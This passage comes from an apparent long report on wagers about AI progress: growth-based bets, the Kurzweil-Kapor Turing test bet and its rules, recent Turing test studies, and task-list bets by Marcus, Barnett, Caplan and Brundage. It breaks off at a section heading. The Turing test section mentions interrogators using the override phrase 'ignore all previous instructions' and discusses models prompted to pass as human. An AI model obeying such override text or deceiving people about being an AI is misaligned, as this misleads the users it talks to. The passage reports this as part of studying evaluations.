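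The threshold is therefore high even for people who expect AI to speed up growth greatly. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15% a year. If growth landed almost anywhere in that range, Amodei would be right and MacAskill would still lose. The bet is a better test of the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

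### Seventeen conditions at once

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer tried to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically "normal" on 14 February 2029. Alexander had argued in 2019 that AI could restore the old link between wealth and research. DeBoer chose economic statistics because, as Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him, terms like AGI and "the Singularity" "aren't scientifically defined and let people move the goalposts endlessly".

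DeBoer defined "normal" with 17 conditions, all of which had to hold. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them. Unemployment could not exceed 18%. GDP had to stay between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity could not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. Other conditions covered wages, share prices, profits, inflation and inequality.

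Most of these limits are very wide. GDP would have to grow by more than 10.5% a year for three years to break the upper limit. In a comment on Kling's page, deBoer explains that unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he struggled to find limits that no ordinary catastrophe would break. He never excluded such catastrophes, so a severe pandemic could still have made him lose the bet.

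But a person who needs 17 conditions to hold loses if any one fails. If each condition has an independent 99% chance of holding, the chance that all 17 hold is 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. At 95% each, it falls to 42%.

In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* put the chance of each condition at between 71% and 92%. The conditions are far from independent, because the same slump would raise unemployment, cut wages and sink the stock market. The chance that all of them held would be only 8% if they were independent, and 71%, the lowest single figure, if they were as closely linked as possible. In February, traders had put the chance for the full set at 61%, much nearer to 71% than to 8%.

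The separate prices are probably too low. A trader who buys at 92% and is right earns only 8.7% over almost three years, so few people bother to push the price of a near-certainty up to 99%.

For the condition at 71%, deBoer promised that no "occupational category" of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics would lose half its jobs. He did not say whether he meant the bureau's 23 major groups or the more than 800 detailed occupations within them. Suppose each category has a one in a thousand chance of halving within three years, independently of the rest. The chance that none halves is then 98% for the 23 major groups but only 45% for 800 occupations. One trader named interpreters and translators as an occupation already very vulnerable to AI. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance but thought this condition rash, since some tiny sub-category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. *zeshen's Shortform*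 sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. So Alexander could have won $5,000 because translators lost half their jobs, even if the rest of the economy had changed little.

Conditions joined by "or" have the opposite effect, so Barnett's energy clause and Karnofsky's clause on halving help them. A bet on one figure avoids the problem because there is only one way to be wrong. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, describes a wager on whether US unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027. Grilo donates $2,000 if it does and Manheim donates $1,000 if it doesn't, which implies a 33% chance of high unemployment. However, unemployment alone is a much weaker test of whether the economy is normal.

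Alexander didn't accept the three-year term. In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said it might take a few more years to affect the economy so deeply. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote.

According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a typical retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The charge seems unfair to Alexander. DeBoer attributes the extravagant claim, that half of all jobs would vanish within a couple of years, to Amodei. Alexander's request for ten years fits the median he gave.

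DeBoer had a better reason to hesitate. Several of the limits concern total change since February 2026, so keeping them unchanged would have made "the same bet for 2036" a very different one. Over ten years, average growth of 3.1% a year would take GDP past the 35% limit, and productivity growth of 1.9% a year would pass a 20% limit. TBPN gives productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025. Alexander could therefore have won through growth that had nothing to do with AI. To keep the bet equivalent, the two men would have had to recalculate the limits for the longer period, and they left it unsettled.

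### Would a Singularity show up in GDP?

TBPN also reports deBoer's main historical argument, that the internet and the smartphone reshaped culture and society, yet American growth is nearly the same as in the mid-1990s. This is a good reason to bet that growth statistics will stay normal, but also a reason to doubt that normal statistics mean little has changed. The Industrial Revolution, an even larger example, changed how most people in Britain lived and worked, while the British economy typically grew by only 1 or 2% a year. A bet on 15% growth in a single year would have lost.

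This is partly because GDP weights goods by what people pay for them. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester in 2018. Farming became far more productive, but corn became cheap and people spent their money on other things, so the effect on GDP was modest. If AI makes legal advice or software almost free, the effect on GDP could be similarly modest.

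Growth figures can also miss the value of free services. If a free chatbot writes someone a contract that a lawyer would have charged $300 for, that person is better off, but recorded spending on legal work falls by $300. Statisticians can try to adjust for cheaper and better services, but they find this difficult. Moll and Imas agree that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI.

A sector can also grow extremely fast while it is still too small to have much effect on GDP. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper that found the "AI economy" in the United States was growing by about 2,000% a year and tried to explain why this is hard to see in GDP. If a sector makes up 0.01% of the economy, growing by 2,000%, or 21-fold, adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth. Two more years at that pace would make the sector almost as large as the whole economy is now, so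 either its growth slows, falling prices keep its share small, or GDP growth clearly rises. Bettors on the two sides disagree about which of these will happen.

Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter and co-founded Anthropic, has made a forecast that shows how poorly the thresholds match the word "singularity". According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), he argued that US output could reach that level under "singularity-like" conditions. Starting from about $32 trillion in 2026, that would take average growth of roughly 8% a year. MacAskill could therefore lose his bet even if Clark's singularity-like conditions arrived on schedule.

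Economic effects also lag behind capabilities. Moll and Imas write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but Moll has bet $40,000 that it won't lead to 15% growth by the end of 2033. Alexander, who is far more bullish about the economy, also allows several years between AGI and its full effects. Kling thought deBoer would probably win at three years, but expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be broken within six or eight. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 must also see a 40% chance that 15% growth follows by 2033 to break even on MacAskill's side, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

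Because of the delay, fast growth would be stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than its absence would be against one. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of an explosion by 2031, with a 40% chance of 15% growth by 2033 if it happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Seeing that growth should raise this person's confidence in the explosion from 50% to 98%, while not seeing it should lower their confidence only to 38%. Moll could therefore win the bet without providing much evidence against an explosion. A later deadline or a lower threshold would make his win more informative, but a lower threshold would also make it easier for the believers to win through ordinary good fortune. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested comparing how long output takes to double instead.

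Only Karnofsky's bet deals with output that machines produce for themselves. Caplan's account refers to world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, without selling anything to people or attacking them. Official statistics might omit this output because the machines belong to no country, but Caplan, who is both a party to the bet and its judge, has promised to count it. The BEA has not promised to do so, and if such an economy appeared in 2032, MacAskill's side would therefore probably owe Moll and Ho $60,000.

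## Has the Turing test worked as a win condition?

Economic growth may lag years behind the machines that cause it, so a bettor may prefer to test a machine directly. The best-known wager of this kind is Long Bet 1, which Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made in 2002. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Under the terms in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

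### From a parlour game to a contract

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He based it on a parlour game in which judges try to tell a hidden man from a hidden woman. In the usual modern version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, each trying to seem human. The computer passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing also guessed that by about 2000 a judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, notes that this prediction was not part of the test.

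Turing did not specify how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kapor and Kurzweil spent months filling these gaps, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules they reached. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, appoints someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils. The judges do not know the foils, who compete with the computer to seem human.

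Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by instant message, for two hours each:

3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours = 24 hours

That is one trial. A session has at least three trials, so it takes 72 hours of interviews or more, and the judges spend 18 of those hours questioning the computer. In each trial the computer has to meet two thresholds:

- **Verdict:** at least two of the three judges say that it is human.
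- **Ranking:** each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

The ranking threshold is harder to meet. Suppose the judges can only guess which candidate is the computer, and each names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine. Each judge has a 75% chance of calling the computer human, so it meets the verdict threshold 84% of the time. But it meets the ranking threshold only slightly more than half the time, because it is competing with three equally convincing people.

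The rules do not specify how to combine the three trials. If the computer has an even chance of passing each trial, it will pass at least one 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5%. The committee would have to settle this before a session, since the choice could decide the bet.

Kurzweil can call for sessions before 2029 and choose the computer if he finds the money. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. He wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

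The two men also had to define "human", and their definition excludes anyone who has enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. They were probably thinking of cyborgs, but read literally, the clause could disqualify people who rely on a chatbot at work.

### Tacit knowledge against brain scans

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a machine would lack the experiences that people have through their bodies and emotions. He thought most human knowledge about such experiences is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A machine that learned from books would therefore never acquire it, and a smart judge could expose the gap by asking about it. Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both relied on recalling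 facts. He also pointed to AI's record of failed promises. In the 1980s, for example, investors put large sums into companies building expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, and many of those companies failed.

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. He put the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary silicon chips to match it before 2020. For the software, he expected engineers to copy the brain. He thought that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. The resulting machine would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. Kurzweil believed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

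Kurzweil also accepted that the test was biased against the machine. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he pointed out that a computer must invent a human life story, which is harder than remembering a real one, so it would have to surpass human intelligence to pass. He wrote that this was "what I'm betting on."

The machines that have come closest to passing the test are large language models, which neither Kapor nor Kurzweil described. They learn mainly from text, without any scan of a brain, and Kapor said that a method close to this would fail. Kurzweil was right that reading would matter, but he expected machines to learn by reading after engineers had copied the brain.

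### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, reported that it had fooled 33% of the judges and that Turing had never set a percentage for passing. *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard University blog, said the judges were right almost 70% of the time, in chats of only five minutes.

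People from around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he rejected the result in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014). He objected that the persona restricted the conversation, because judges would forgive a foreign child for odd answers, and that five minutes gave naive judges too little time. In his own chat with Goostman, he said he had a bowl with two marbles and had added two more. When he asked how many there were, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. In his 2005 book, he had predicted that people would announce a pass too early and that he would probably help to debunk the claims.

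Kapor agreed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and he replied "Not at all". Kurzweil's rejection is more impressive, since he stood to gain, but he could hardly have claimed a win under the terms. They require a program to fool two judges in three, whereas Goostman had fooled one in three, and they require interviews 24 times as long as Goostman's.

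### What today's models can pass

Recent results are much harder to dismiss. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, released their first results in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, then chose which one was human.

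OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s included as a check, won 23%.

Interrogators who could not tell a machine from a person would choose the machine half the time, so GPT-4.5's 73% win rate does not show that it was indistinguishable from a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this point and argues that language models have passed only a very simple version of the test, at which people do badly. If the interrogators had reversed their answers, they would have been right 73% of the time. They noticed a difference but had the wrong idea of what a person sounds like, and judges can correct that mistake with practice.

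To see whether more time would help people detect the models, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new online participants for 15-minute games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. LLaMa had won 65% against online participants in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped, although a difference this size could be chance. These figures don't show how either model would do in two hours.

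The longest recent test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish text than English. They let the model write its own instructions for seeming human, which answers the complaint that models succeed partly because of researchers' elaborate prompts. The 36 games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

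This sounds close to the terms of the bet, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average and had to answer another judge's questions during the same session. Thirty-six games are also too few to show that the judges were merely guessing. On the study's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.03, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, which makes small studies easier to pass than large ones.

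| Test | Time | Judges | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bet 1 | 2 hours with each candidate | Three, chosen by the committee | Two of three needed, plus the ranking |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes, shared with a person | Students and paid online participants | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 | 15 minutes, shared with a person | Paid online participants | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Volunteers from a university database | 44% |

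None of these tests ranked a machine against three people, and neither bettor helped to choose the judges. The choice of judges may matter more than the length of the tests. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. They did best when they typed something strange or used a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried. Kapor or his nominee would presumably look for judges who knew these methods.

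The experiments also test Kapor's reasons for expecting to win. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, and the researchers suggest that the models were trained on a great deal of writing about experiences like being in love. That is strong evidence against Kapor's claim that books leave this knowledge out. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Kapor may still be right about experiences that few people have described in detail.

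The bet's use of text also favours the machine, because a system that fails in speech can still win. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation and found that no system passed as human in more than 38% of cases, while listeners accepted real speakers of English as human 87% of the time.

### A machine that has to play dumb

The test could also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a machine far more capable than people. Suppose an AI system in 2029 reasons better than nearly anyone, and its developers have trained it to be honest. If a judge asks whether it is human, as interrogators did in 19% of Jones and Bergen's games, it will say no and fail. It will also fail if it answers ten hard questions from ten fields so well and so quickly that the judge can tell it isn't a person.

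Existing results already show that a more capable system does not always do better on the Turing test. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 21% of its games, slightly fewer than the vastly less capable ELIZA. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness did not know something any AI would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, and Bergen says it increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than brainpower.

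Under the literal terms of the bet, such a system does not help Kurzweil win. The rules let every candidate give a fictional history, so both men knew that the computer would have to lie. If no computer passes the test by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, whatever else machines can do by then.

Kurzweil has a case based on the test's purpose. The parties may change the rules if they prove to conflict with Turing's "intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine", and a test that rejects a machine for being too clever arguably does. But any change needs Kapor's agreement as long as he is available, and he has good grounds to refuse. His 2002 essay was about how hard it is to impersonate a person, and Kurzweil's reply accepted that doing so would take more than human intelligence. Both men therefore also defended the literal reading when they made the bet.

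One trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought Kurzweil was bound to lose under the strict terms of the bet, because nobody would ever train an AI to lie that well. This seems too strong. Jones and Bergen needed only a written prompt to make ordinary models deceive people for 15 minutes, and Kurzweil could choose a model with public weights and train it further. The trader also suggested that either man might concede, Kurzweil because no suitable machine exists or Kapor because machines are plainly clever enough.

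Some researchers would drop imitation altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* that proposes asking whether an AI system suits its role and empowers the people who work with it, and whether its use benefits society. These may be better questions for a regulator, but they would make poor win conditions because two honest adjudicators could easily disagree on the answers.

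### The price of the bet

Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*. By 30 October 2025, 525 people had answered, and their combined forecast was an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win. Traders on Manifold were less sure, putting his chance at 60% in July 2025 in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market that pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. Both forecasts predate the Finnish test.

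Metaculus also asked when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and the median answer in October 2025 was May 2029. That implies only slightly more than a 50% chance before 2030, so forecasters apparently thought the bet's test was considerably easier, perhaps because its rules do not require expert judges.

Neither man seems to have conceded. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil said he was staying with 2029. He also doubted that 15 minutes was long enough for a Turing test, which is the length of the longer games Jones and Bergen later ran. Kapor's latest public comment on whether a machine has met the terms seems to be "Not at all", from 2014.

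### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, sixteen years after the bet's deadline. In 2002 he argued that a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it", because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons and machines can share knowledge instantly. The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* (2014) went further and argued that passing a genuine Turing test would be enough to launch the Singularity.

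Both arguments assume that a machine that can pass the test must have human-level general intelligence. The persona results weaken that assumption, because they show that changing a model's instructions can double its success rate without making it more intelligent. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at AI research, and a machine could be excellent at that but poor at passing as human, or the reverse.

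AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil seems to justify human-level AI by 2029 with the same trends in hardware and brain scanning that he uses to date the Singularity. If a language model wins the bet for him, his 2029 date will have been right, but the win will provide little evidence for the brain-scanning trend, because building the model will not have required brain scans.

The more likely Kurzweil is to win, the less his win can raise the probability of a Singularity. Suppose someone gives a Singularity by 2045 a 20% chance and gives Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Even if a Singularity were impossible without that win, seeing it would raise the 20% only to 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 24%. A Kapor win could lower the 20% by much more, but only if capable machines had tried to pass and failed. If he wins because nobody entered a machine that would pretend to be human for six hours in each trial,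 the 20% should hardly change.

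## Do lists of tasks make better win conditions?

A machine can fail a Turing test by being too clever or too honest, and a bet on the test depends on a single kind of performance. Several believers and sceptics have instead bet on lists of concrete tasks, such as reading a novel, sitting an exam or proving a theorem. A machine doesn't have to pretend to be human for these tasks, and one odd result doesn't necessarily decide the bet.

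### Five tasks for Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2029. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, challenged him to a $100,000 bet. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He then replaced this definition with five tasks, which he had worked out with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029:

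- watch a film and explain who the characters are and what they want
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. Without that rule, Musk could have won with one program for films, another for novels and a third for proofs, none of them general. If Musk had accepted the original terms, the two men could have spent years arguing over whether separate programs counted.

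Other people quickly joined Marcus's side. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, reported that the pool had grown to $500,000 and that Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk never replied, which reveals little about his beliefs because half a million dollars means almost nothing to him. The sceptics may have been lucky that he ignored them. By January 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. At that probability, each $100 staked against Musk at even odds would lose $92 on average.

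Musk's later forecasts were much easier to bet against. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that to win he would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk was in effect betting on a list of every intellectual task, which left him even more exposed than deBoer was with his 17 economic conditions. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman performance at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk ignored another offer of a million dollars.

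### Seven milestones and a quick defeat

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu did find people to bet with. In April 2022 a forum post put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a set date. Barnett later explained what was wrong with each item.

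| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, or one using 10³⁰ operations | The existing trend would get there in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
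| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert had probably exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still a sound choice |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance, since most drivers cover far more in a lifetime |

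Two people accepted Barnett's offer. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030, so he needed at least two milestones to have a 75% chance of being met by then to break even on average. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Some readers complained that the offer did not contradict the post it answered. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance may well give these easier milestones a higher chance, but not necessarily 75%.

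Barnett conceded in March 2023, less than a year after making the offer, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet, but thought he very likely would. AI systems later met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, including olympiad gold in 2025, but the robot and Tesla conditions remained unmet.

Howard's clairvoyant could have settled nearly all of the seven conditions, so their wording was not the problem. Barnett misjudged MATH because he relied on its reputation. The best published score had been only 6.9%, which made the problems look very hard. He downloaded them only after making the bet, then found that many were simple and that the low score came from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model.

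After losing, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He had said from the start that there was "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and losing did not refute this. One reader urged him to adopt the post's original range of three to seven years, but he refused because wars or regulation could delay the economic effects of very capable software.

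### Exams that nobody had written yet

Barnett took the believer's side in his next bet, against Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm in late 2022. Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of the claims made for them, and expected the same of AI. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five, and loses $500 otherwise. Caplan grades the answers himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace a flawed exam.

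Using the most recent exams is clever because some of them may not exist until shortly before the deadline, so nobody can train a model on their answers in advance. The MATH problems lacked this protection because anyone could download them.

Three months after the bet began, OpenAI's GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He first suspected that it had learned the answers from his blog, but friends assured him that it had not. He then tried an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the top score, and Caplan called the result "the real deal".

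These scores reversed Caplan's odds. He had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. With an even chance of an A on each of six independent exams, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or 11%. After GPT-4's first A, he put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%, which corresponds to about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. His implied estimate of Barnett's chance therefore rose from about 11% to between 85 and 90%, but he did not concede. Barnett graded the first exam independently in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but was not yet sure that current AI could win. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement since.

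GPT-4's marks on the first exam were very uneven. It earned full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing raises mechanics' wages because, as Caplan noted, it failed to apply basic supply and demand. A student with an A in labour economics can usually handle that question. GPT-4 earned the same grade with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, so its A is weaker evidence of what else it can do than a student's would be.

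### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier challenges. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical work so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. Both agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

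They expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks in the table and human experts to manage the next two. They thought the last four would be difficult even for the most capable people alive.

| Task | What decides it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without inventions | Mostly checkable answers | No known trial on the bet's terms |
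| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond the literal text | Mostly checkable answers | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Facts are checkable; quality is taste | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Checkable | Some games beaten, others not |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Citations are checkable; persuasiveness is taste | No known trial on the bet's terms |
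| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Checkable, though proving that no bug remains is hard | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Taste | Apparently unmet |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Taste | Apparently unmet |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Expert judgement | One strong candidate, in mathematics |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Checkable by computer | Probably within reach |

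To win, Brundage needs at least one of the three prize-caliber tasks, because the other seven are not enough. AI must do any prize-caliber task with "little or no human involvement". A few judges' opinion of one screenplay could therefore decide the bet, even though it tests a seemingly broad range of abilities.

Brundage risks $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so the implied probability is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%. The bet shows that Brundage is very confident, but it shows almost nothing about Marcus's view, because he would be right to accept even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of succeeding. The same Metaculus forecasters who were nearly sure that AI would beat Marcus's earlier list gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning. The money is also a weaker test of confidence than it looks, because both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice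 of charity.

A panel chosen by agreement will decide. It has broad discretion and can take months to deliberate. It must judge whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the terms put at about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. AI can succeed at a task even if no company has tried it, which is sensible for obituaries because nobody is likely to build a special system for them. The terms bar ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, and the panel must decide how much is too much.

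Soon after the mathematics task was published, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, objected to it. He and Davis, who had framed the original version, worked out an easier one. A typical research paper relies on a long chain of earlier results, and a computer can check the new proof only if somebody has formalised all of those too. The amended test therefore uses 20 papers that cite only results in existing formal libraries, or results that can be traced back to them within a limited number of extra pages, which they left to be announced. AI must succeed on all 20 papers, so a system that handles 97% of such papers has only about a 54% chance of passing (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

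The machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that AI can now do this kind of work. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) put the formal version at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude formalised an argument it had helped to find, whereas the bet calls for formalising other people's papers. Nobody seems to have run the 20-paper trial, but a system that can produce a proof on that scale should manage most ordinary papers.

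The same proof is the best candidate for the discovery task, though the panel would have to accept mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, as science. The larger difficulty is human involvement. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" and that Claude then far outpaced him near the finish. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, so one person's work over that period would fit within ten person-weeks. $20,000 could depend on whether his guidance counts as "little", which is a matter of opinion.

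Results from games are more mixed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores predictions made that January, reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and found that AI struggled to improve with experience. By August, no system had shown that it could learn "almost any" new game within minutes or hours, as the bet requires.

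The forecaster also described AI agents' writing as still poor, which suggests that Pulitzer-caliber books are some way off. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, he wrote before the Riemann proof, and he did not go through the ten tasks one by one. His count seems too low given the mathematics task, and probably the novel task too, since Metaculus forecasters had given a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. He seems more likely to be right about the prize-caliber writing.

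### Litt concedes early

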